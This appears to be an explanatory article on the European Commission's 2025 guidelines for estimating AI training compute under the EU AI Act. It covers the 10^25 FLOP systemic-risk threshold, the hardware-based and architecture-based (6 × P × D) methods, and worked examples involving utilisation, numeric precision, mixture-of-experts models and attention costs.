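# How the European Commission says AI training compute should be estimated

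## Why does EU law need an estimate of training compute?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies that put these models on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, must document them. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. EU legislators chose to identify the most advanced models by their training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, which a provider can work out without running the finished model. They set the threshold at 10^25 operations.

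A provider can't read a model's training compute off a meter, so it has to estimate the amount from records of its chips or from the model's design, often before training has finished. Article 51(2) of the Act sets the 10^25 threshold but gives no method for making this estimate. The European Commission published a method in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission is the EU's executive, and it enforces Chapter V through a department called the AI Office.

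### Counting operations

A model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Language models take their input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. For example, a model might have only two parameters, 0.5 and 2, and receive a token represented by the numbers 4 and 3. In a forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by the matching input number and adds the results: 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 8. The two multiplications and one addition make three floating-point operations, or FLOP, so called because the computer holds the numbers in floating-point format, its version of scientific notation.

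Suppose the right answer was 10. The training program subtracts 10 from 8 to get the error, −2, which takes one FLOP. In the backward pass, it multiplies the error by each input to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This gives −8 and −6 and takes two more FLOP. It then shifts each parameter by a hundredth of those amounts in the direction that shrinks the error, to 0.58 and 2.06, which takes another four. Including the three FLOP used to compute the original answer, the total is ten. The model's answer for the same token has moved from 8 to 8.5.

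Training repeats this many times. The European Commission's annex describes an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. The Commission estimates its training compute at about 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly nine billion FLOP per token. The threshold in Article 51(2) is about sixty times higher than that total.

Training usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform very many of these operations at once. Their speed is measured in FLOP/second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/second for one such chip, the H100. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need a little under twelve days. Article 51(2) concerns only the total, which is the same in both cases, so a provider cannot stay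 below the threshold by training slowly.

### What follows from crossing 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These are capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act classifies a model that has them as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds loss of control over the model as another example.

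The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also track and report serious incidents, protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse, and notify the Commission that the model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. Crossing the threshold changes more for providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, because they lose the exemptions available below it from several documentation duties.

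All this applies as soon as the model meets the condition, even if the European Commission has made no decision. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, whatever its training compute, does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission has already ruled out the argument that safeguards have dealt with the risk, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain.

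The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a model with systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The threshold therefore does not finally decide which models belong in the class, but it does decide who has to make the case, which matters a good deal to a provider near the threshold.

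### Why legislators and the Commission chose compute

The official reasoning is mostly practical. A model's training compute is typically proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by its number of training examples, so one threshold can replace separate limits on the size of the model and its training data. Providers can also estimate compute fairly easily and before training begins, whereas test scores cannot be measured until there is a model to test. Recital 112 of the Act (a recital is an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) notes that developers plan and allocate their computing resources before training, so they can know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold.

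The AI Office's April 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, called compute "currently the best metric for legal certainty". It judged benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, "still too immature" to support reliable criteria for deciding which models count as general-purpose. This position favours a number that companies can check over one that tracks capability closely.

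In both the draft and the final guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Two unnamed models in the annex show part of the problem. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model used about 1.7 times as much compute with less than a sixth of the parameters, but these figures don't show which model is more capable.

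Compute also doesn't measure the quality of the data or the training methods. When a provider contests its model's classification, the European Commission strongly advises it to supply details of both, along with the model's architecture and the tools the model will use.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to capture models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise as capabilities improve. The threshold must therefore be updated as well. Article 51(3) lets the Commission do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to take account of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

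### Two further thresholds in the guidelines

The guidelines need the same number in two other places, where the consequences are milder but the range of companies affected is much wider.

| Threshold | What it helps to decide | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Whether the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk | Article 51(2) of the AI Act |
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Whether a model is a general-purpose AI model at all | The guidelines (indicative) |
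| More than a third of the original model's training compute | Whether a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself | The guidelines (indicative) |

Legislators wrote the 10^25 FLOP threshold into the Act, but the European Commission set the other two figures in the table and can change them by rewriting its guidelines. It has already done so once. The April 2025 draft set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP, and three months later the Commission raised it tenfold. It explained that the models below 10^23 FLOP it had relied on came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

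"Indicative" means that there are exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the 10^23 threshold but is not a general-purpose AI model, because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. This second exception may apply more often than the word "exceptionally" in the guidelines suggests. Recital 98 of the Act, on which the Commission bases its criterion, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The 3.8-billion-parameter model from the annex fits that description if 3.3 trillion tokens counts as a large amount of data, but it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

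The one-third test applies to companies that further train somebody else's model. If training the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that uses more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes, on this test, the provider of the modified model. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated large and small models differently. If the original model carries systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the company that modified it takes on the corresponding duties.

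If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. This fallback is nearly always stricter. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier who knows the figure can use up to 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, while one who does not know it can use only about 3.3 × 10^24. Companies therefore have a reason to estimate other companies' training compute as well as their own. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold today and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

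### Legal status and history

The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, and a provider could in principle persuade it that the Commission has misread the Act. But the guidelines still carry weight in practice, because the Commission has the exclusive power to enforce Chapter V and has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The annex also gives providers little reason to object to its methods, since they may use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

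The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on how to classify models. The AI Office consulted on its draft guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and aimed to publish the final version in May or June. But member states saw an intermediate version on 30 June, and the Commission published the final text on 18 July. The obligations in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

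The Act has been amended since then, but Article 51 and its threshold of 10^25 FLOP are unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It drew attention mainly for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. In the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the only change to Chapter V replaces one paragraph of Article 56, on how the Commission and the member states' board assess codes of practice. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* lists the rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, among the parts that continue as planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from November, gives the same starting dates for the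 obligations and for the power to fine.

The guidelines also appear to be unamended. In May 2026, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the July 2025 text, and no later revision had come to light by December 2026. A revision could still come at fairly short notice, because the Commission has undertaken to review the guidelines as soon as practical experience, technology or a court ruling makes it necessary. Experience of enforcement has begun to build up. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

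## How does the hardware-based method work?

A provider pays for its chips and for the hours they run, so it usually has good records of both. The hardware-based method turns those records into an estimate of training compute. The European Commission gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. The inputs are:

- N, the number of GPUs or other chips in use
- L, the time for which the provider used them, in seconds
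- H, the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/second, which manufacturers publish in datasheets
- U, the utilisation, or the average share of that peak speed that the chips actually reached

N × L is the total chip time, which providers often record in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). H × U is the average chip's actual speed, which is well below its peak. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says this is because chips can move data through their memory only so fast and some calculations can't start until others have finished.

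### The Commission's own example

The annex applies the formula to Model B, an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters. Its published documentation gives 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/second and a utilisation of 50%. The calculation then runs:

- 200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds
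- 7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/second = 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP, if the chips had always run at peak speed
- 2.16 × 10^23 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds the result to 10^23. The calculation doesn't need a separate chip count, because the GPU-hours already account for both the number of chips and how long they ran.

Only the GPU-hours in this calculation come from Model B's own records. The utilisation is a guess. In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission (2025) used 56% for Model B and got 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It took that figure from the documentation of a language model, although Model B generates images. The final annex uses 50% without explaining the change, and assumes the same for Model H, a language model trained on H100s.

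### A run close to the threshold

Model B is a hundred times too small to matter for systemic risk, so this example uses a larger, hypothetical run. Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and that the largest runs usually last two to four months. Suppose a provider trains for 80 days on H100s, using 2,000 chips for the first 20 days and 4,000 for the remaining 60. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/second, and utilisation is 40% throughout.

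The European Commission tells providers to apply the formula separately to each period in which the number of chips stays constant, and then add the results.

| Period | Chips | Seconds | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 days | 2,000 | 1,728,000 | 1.37 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Next 60 days | 4,000 | 5,184,000 | 8.20 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | | | 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP |

The model's training compute is just below 10^25 FLOP. At 42% utilisation, the same chips running for the same 80 days would have put it just above that figure.

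Splitting the run into periods accounts for how long the provider used each number of chips. It had 4,000 chips for three quarters of the 80 days and 2,000 for the rest, so the correct average is 3,500. If it mistakenly used 3,000, the midpoint between 2,000 and 4,000, it would get 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too low by the amount of compute used in the first 20 days.

In a very large cluster, though, the number of working chips rarely stays constant. Erben and colleagues say that with 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. A provider that started a new period at each failure would divide an 80-day run into nearly 4,000 periods. Adding up the GPU-hours gives the same total with much less work, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept such aggregate figures instead of logs for every chip.

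Interruptions also affect utilisation. If all the chips stand idle for four days out of 80, the provider can either leave those days out of L or keep them in and lower the average utilisation from 40% to 38%. Keeping them in without lowering utilisation makes the estimate 5% too high. The effect may be smaller in practice. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced its utilisation by only about 1%.

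A provider can also use the formula before training starts by entering expected values, including a forecast of utilisation. If utilisation is 36% instead of 40%, training the same model takes about a ninth longer, and the total is still 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that lowers U but leaves L at 80 days will get 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little compute to finish training the model. Lower utilisation reduces the total only if the provider plans to stop training on a fixed date.

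### Three meanings of utilisation

The annex calls for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it. Engineers use "utilisation" for at least three different quantities, and when an estimate is near the threshold, the choice between them can determine whether it falls above or below.

The narrowest measure of utilisation is model FLOP utilisation. It counts only the operations that the model's design requires, one forward pass and one backward pass for each piece of training data, and divides them by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as its typical range for training language models.

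Another version counts every operation that the chips execute. This count can be considerably higher, mainly because of a technique for saving memory. A forward pass produces many intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later and which take a lot of memory to store. PyTorch's *Activation Checkpointing Techniques* describes how the training program can instead keep only the inputs to a part of the model and run that part again when the backward pass needs the activations.

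The second run adds operations but doesn't train the model any further. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so repeating the forward pass raises the total from about three forward passes' worth of operations to four, an increase of about a third. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, part of the manual for one of the company's training tools, puts the increase at 30% for each layer (one of the stacked blocks that make up the model) that the program recomputes in full. Many providers recompute only some of the layers, so their increase is smaller.

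The third quantity is the "GPU utilisation" that common monitoring tools display, which is the percentage of time the chip was running any program. It does not measure speed, so a chip that runs a badly written program all day at a tenth of its peak speed can still show 100%.

Suppose that the provider in the 80-day example recomputes every layer and that its monitoring tool shows the chips as busy 95% of the time. All three percentages are correct descriptions of the same run, but they produce very different estimates:

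| What the percentage measures | Value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations the model requires, as a share of peak | 40% | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All operations executed, as a share of peak | 52% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Time during which the chip was busy | 95% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the first estimate is below the threshold, and it is the one that fits the Commission's rules. The European Commission says providers need not count the recomputation of activations to save memory, and model FLOP utilisation already excludes it. A provider that has measured all executed operations can get the same estimate by dividing by 1.3, if it recomputed every layer. There is no similar correction for the busy percentage, which providers shouldn't use in the formula.

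To measure model FLOP utilisation, engineers usually count how many tokens the cluster processes per second and multiply by the number of operations the model needs per token. If the model in the example needs 6 × 10^11 operations per token and 4,000 chips process 2.64 million tokens per second, the chips perform 1.58 × 10^18 useful operations per second, which is 40% of their combined peak.

When the provider puts this 40% into the formula, it multiplies by the same number of chips and the same peak speed that it has just divided by. These cancel out, leaving the number of tokens times the operations per token. Over 80 days the cluster processes about 16 trillion tokens, and 16 trillion times 6 × 10^11 is 9.6 × 10^24. The result may well be right, but it is in effect an architecture-based estimate, so the provider can't use it as an independent check on the architecture-based method. For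 an independent check, it would need to measure the operations on the chips themselves and then subtract the recomputed ones.

A provider that hasn't measured its own utilisation has to use the typical range, which is wide. The example run would use 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.4 × 10^25 at 60%, so knowing the chips and the number of days isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold the model falls on. The range also helps catch mistakes, because a reported utilisation of 80% or 90% is probably the share of time the chips were busy, or a share of the wrong peak speed.

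### Which peak speed?

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. Common formats use 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean lower precision. Erben and colleagues note that a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. The 989 trillion FLOP/second that the Commission uses for the H100 is its peak for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 can reach about twice that speed.

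The European Commission requires providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, even though a chip can perform it much faster. The best argument for this rule is that precision makes little difference to the finished model. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If the Commission counted low-precision operations as less, a provider could halve its reported compute by switching to a lower-precision format and still have nearly the same model.

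Because operations count equally whatever their precision, it is important to use the peak for the precision used in training. If the provider in the example switched entirely to 8-bit numbers and still reached 40% of the higher peak, it would perform the same number of operations in 40 days instead of 80. If it then put 40 days into the formula but left H at 989 trillion, it would get 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, half the true figure.

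The equal-counting rule doesn't determine which peak to use when one run mixes several number formats, as large training runs now commonly do. The choice is often simple. Nearly all the work in training consists of matrix multiplications, which are large batches of multiplications and additions. A provider may do these in 16-bit numbers and keep 32-bit numbers for a few steps that need more precision. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak for the matrix multiplications and ignoring the other work, because it is negligible.

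Choosing the peak performance figure is harder when the matrix multiplications use two number formats. In April the European Commission told providers to take a weighted average of the two formats' peaks, but it didn't say what the weights should be. The final text omits this instruction and mentions averaging only for different types of chip.

The estimate depends on the missing weights. Suppose that 70% of the operations use 8-bit numbers and 30% use 16-bit numbers. Weighting the two peaks by these shares gives about 1,680 trillion FLOP/second. But an 8-bit operation takes half as long as a 16-bit one, so the chips spend less than 70% of their time on 8-bit operations. Weighting by time gives the correct figure, about 1,520 trillion FLOP/second, so the first average is about a tenth too high.

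Erben and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for chips that run work in several formats at once, which is to use the peak for the smallest format. They accept that the estimate may be too high because they think overestimating suits a law concerned with risk. In the example, the estimate would be 30% too high. If only a tenth of the operations used 8-bit numbers, it would be 90% too high, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for accuracy within 30%. The approach is a sensible precaution for a regulator that lacks better information, but a provider that knows its own training program should be able to estimate more accurately. When the format changes between phases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the precision of each phase.

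A provider that has measured its own utilisation can avoid most of these problems by using the same peak to calculate utilisation and to estimate compute. The 8-bit run achieves about 791 trillion FLOP/second, which is 40% of 1,978 trillion or 80% of 989 trillion. Using the wrong peak distorts the estimate when the utilisation figure comes from elsewhere, such as another company's documentation or a general assumption like the 50% for Model B.

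#### Sparsity

Datasheets can also overstate the speed of chips that take advantage of sparsity, which means that many of a model's parameters are zero. In the pattern that NVIDIA's chips support, half the parameters in each small group are zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that involve them. Manufacturers may count these skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised peak speed.

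Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the higher figure that assumes it is usually wrong for estimating training compute. In April the European Commission noted that its figure of 300 trillion FLOP/second for the A100 assumed a 16-bit format and no sparsity. The final annex keeps this figure for Model B but omits the note. A reader who looked up the A100 and used the figure with sparsity would get about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for Model B instead of 10^23.

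For a provider that does train with sparsity, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations on nonzero parameters, and say that the hardware-based method needs a matching peak speed. They don't specify which peak speed to use, but it should presumably be the ordinary one, since the advertised figure for sparsity includes the operations they want to leave out.

#### Different types of chip

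When a provider uses several types of chip, the European Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the whole period at about the same utilisation, but not if some types run for longer than others.

For example, a provider might train on 4,000 A100s for 60 days, then replace them with 4,000 H100s and train for another 20. The number of chips stays the same, so the instruction to split the run when the number changes doesn't apply, at least on a literal reading. The run uses equal numbers of each type, so the average peak is 644.5 trillion FLOP/second per chip. At 40% utilisation, this gives 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the 80 days. Calculating the two periods separately gives 5.2 × 10^24, so averaging makes the estimate more than a third too high. If the A100s had run for 20 days and the H100s for 60, averaging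 would have made it about a fifth too low.

A provider can fix this by calculating the compute for each type of chip separately, using that chip's hours and utilisation, and adding the results. This goes slightly beyond the wording of the annex, but a provider may use any method it judges accurate enough.

### Strengths and limits

An advantage of the hardware-based method is that it works for any training technique. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran its model many times to evaluate possible positions. Someone estimating its training compute from the model's design would have to work out the number of these runs. The hardware-based method already includes them, because the chips were in use during those runs. The method also needs no adjustment for models that use only some of their parameters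 for each token, because the chips never perform the operations for the unused ones.

The hardware-based method also lets a provider keep most of its secrets. Erben and colleagues point out that developers may regard a model's design and the size of its training data as proprietary, while figures on chips and their utilisation are typically less sensitive. They recommend the hardware-based method as the main one for regulators partly for this reason, and also because it is simple and does not depend on the technique used.

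The argument about secrecy is weaker if the provider has worked out its utilisation from tokens per second, because the percentage then depends on the number of operations per token, and therefore on the model's design. The provider can report the 40% without revealing the calculation, but then outsiders can't check the most important input.

The method is weakest when the rules count only some of the work on a chip, because the formula gives a single total for everything the chips did. If a tenth of the chip time in the 80-day run went on testing the model, which the European Commission doesn't require providers to count, the provider would have to subtract those hours itself to get from 9.6 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It can work out the hours from its schedule if training and testing ran at different times, but not if they shared a chip at the same moment. According to Erben and colleagues,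 current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for two programs on one GPU.

A provider could run the excluded work on separate chips, but moving data between the two groups of chips may slow training. Erben and colleagues think the two kinds of work probably rarely share chips in the largest runs, because managing memory is difficult when a chip holds two models. They still advised against a definition of training compute that excludes particular techniques, partly because such sharing is possible, and the Commission's definition excludes several.

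A developer can't use the formula for computation on somebody else's machines. Many developers train their models partly on text generated by another company's model. They often buy this text through an API, which lets their software send requests to the other model and receive its answers. The Commission counts the operations used to generate such text unless the text is publicly accessible. The buyer doesn't know how many chips generated the text, what type they were or how well they ran, but it does know how many tokens it paid for. It can still estimate the operations if it has some idea of how many the other model performs per token.

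## How does the architecture-based method work?

The second method in the annex needs no records of chips or running time. The provider works out from the model's design how many operations one step of training takes, then multiplies by the number of steps. The European Commission gives this general rule:

C = number of forward passes × number of operations per full pass

A full pass is one forward pass plus the backward pass that follows it. The rule covers essentially every general-purpose AI model today, because they all learn through forward and backward passes. The simplest way to apply it to a language model is to count one full pass per token. In practice, training programs put thousands of tokens through the model at once, so there are fewer passes with more operations in each, but the total number of operations is the same.

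### Where the six comes from

Counting the operations in a full pass is the harder part. For some language models, the Commission offers a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission cites Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how language models improve with size, data and compute. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

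- In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two FLOP.
- In the backward pass, the training program multiplies the error by the same input number to find how much the parameter contributed, and adds the result to a total for all the tokens since the last update. This takes two more.
- The program also multiplies the error by the parameter and adds the product to the error for the layer below, so that it can correct that layer too. This takes the last two.

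The toy model with the parameters 0.5 and 2 needed ten FLOP for one token, while the shortcut would give twelve. The model had no layer below to pass the error to and no results from other tokens to add up. But four of its ten FLOP went to updating both parameters, which the program did right after that one token. Updates are much rarer in real training. Kaplan and colleagues mostly updated their models once every 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens, so the updates added almost nothing to the FLOP per token.

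The annex uses the shortcut for six of its eight example models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, so each token takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 = 2.28 × 10^10 FLOP. Multiplying by its 3.3 trillion training tokens gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

D includes repeated tokens. The provider of Model G trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the European Commission sets D at about 10 trillion and estimates 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token only once would make the estimate 164 times too low.

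The multiplier changes if the provider freezes some of the parameters, leaving them unchanged while training the others. Developers sometimes do this when they add images or audio to an existing language model. The program no longer computes how much a frozen parameter contributed to the error, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per token for it instead of six. If no parameters in the layers below are being trained, the program doesn't need to pass the error back through the frozen parameter either, and only the two FLOP of the forward pass remain.

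### Which models fit the shortcut?

The European Commission says the shortcut works for "some dense" large language models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models today. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. The Commission doesn't explain the word "some", but the formula works only if training performs the six operations for each parameter once per token, and not every model meets this condition.

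Some image models, for example, use the same parameters many times. A convolutional model slides a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the image and repeats the calculation at each position. If there are 64 × 64 positions, the model uses each parameter in the filter 4,096 times per image. Erben and colleagues point out that the compute of such models depends heavily on the size of the image, which isn't in the formula.

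Models that store their parameters in very few bits are a more disputable case. Erben and colleagues suggest a multiplier as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that uses one bit per parameter. They find that an ordinary 16-bit model needs about 38 times as much energy as BitNet for one multiplication and one addition, and they divide six by that ratio. But the ratio reflects the energy used per operation, not the number of operations, so the multiplier conflicts with the Commission's rule that all operations count equally whatever their precision. The annex also doesn't settle whether one-bit operations count as floating-point operations.

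### Active and total parameters

The most important exception near the systemic-risk threshold is the mixture-of-experts model. Most of the parameters in a layer are divided into groups, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that process a token are called the active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the total down by layer. Most layers have 11.5 billion parameters, of which 11.3 billion belong to 257 experts with 44 million each. The total of 37 billion active parameters is consistent with each token using nine of the 257 experts.

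*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. The choice of P then makes a difference of a factor of 18:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion active | 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 671 billion total | 6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first estimate is a third of the systemic-risk threshold and the second is six times the threshold.

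In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission defined P as the number of parameters "active per forward pass" and allowed the shortcut for any large transformer, including mixture-of-experts models. In July it redefined P as the total number of parameters and limited the shortcut to dense models, without giving a reason. The new version is consistent, because all of a dense model's parameters are active in each forward pass. But it is easier to misuse, since a reader who copies the formula and overlooks the word "dense" will enter all 671 billion parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones.

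The final version of the shortcut doesn't cover DeepSeek-V3, so anyone estimating the model's training compute has to use the general rule. That rule is based on the number of operations in a full pass, and idle experts perform none. Each active parameter still accounts for about six operations per token, so the right estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting only active parameters.

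DeepSeek's chip time rules out the higher figure as well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million in all. Even if the chips had run at the H100's 8-bit peak speed the whole time, they would have performed only about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Using total parameters is risky even though it can only raise the estimate, because a higher estimate for the original model also raises the limit for companies that modify it. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit would rise from 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 3.3 × 10^24) to 2.0 × 10^25 (a third of 6.0 × 10^25). A company that made this mistake, but estimated its own training correctly from its chip records, could pass the real limit many times over without realising that it had become a provider.

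If the company used the same wrong P for both models, the errors would cancel out. When a modifier trains the whole model without changing its size, the one-third test depends only on the number of tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit would be about 4.9 trillion tokens.

#### Vocabulary tables

P has a smaller problem even in dense models. A language model starts with a table, called an embedding, that holds a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a token's row takes no multiplication and leaves the rest of the table unused. At the output, the model uses a table of the same size to score every possible next token, and this step multiplies by every parameter in the table. Some models use one table for both steps.

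DeepSeek-V3 has two separate tables of 927 million parameters each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*. Including the first in P would add about 2.5% to an estimate based on 37 billion active parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues leave these tables out of their parameter count, so their compute estimate omits the final scoring step. Researchers still use this convention, for example in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025). The European Commission asks for the total number of parameters, but says in a footnote that 6 × P × D equals the "non-embedding compute", which is true only if P excludes the tables.

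Including the tables' parameters is the better choice here because it captures the scoring step. That step can be a substantial part of the work in a small model, where the tables hold a larger share of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues) examines why Kaplan and colleagues and a later study reached very different conclusions about the best model size for a given amount of compute. It identifies the last layer's compute as one of three causes.

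### The cost of attention

The shortcut also leaves out some of the work in attention, a step in every transformer that compares each token with the tokens before it. This helps the model work out, for example, which person a pronoun refers to. The comparisons multiply numbers that the model has calculated from the text, so a count of operations per parameter misses them. The work also grows with the length of the text, because the 80,000th token has ten times as many tokens before it as the 8,000th.

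The size of the omission depends on the context length, which is the number of tokens the model processes as one text, and on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. For a transformer of standard proportions, Kaplan and colleagues give these formulas:

- Parameters = 12 × layers × width²
- Operations with parameters, per token = 2 × parameters = 24 × layers × width²
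- Operations for attention, per token = 2 × layers × context length × width

These are for the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations of each kind, so the ratio between them stays the same. Dividing the third line by the second gives:

attention ÷ parameter work = context length ÷ (12 × width)

One model Kaplan and colleagues discuss has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives it about 1.5 billion parameters. With their usual context length of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 1,024 ÷ 19,200, or about 5%, to the shortcut's estimate.

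Erben and colleagues checked the shortcut on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. About 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that accounts for text length gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut's estimate is about 6% too low. They conclude that the shortcut works remarkably well and recommend it for each phase of training in most cases.

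The average combines very different figures for short and long texts. If attention explains the whole gap, it added about 4% to the shortcut's figure at 8,000 tokens and more than 60% at 131,000. Nearly half of the missing operations would then come from the long texts, which were used in only one twentieth of the training. If Meta had used long texts throughout, the total would have been about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

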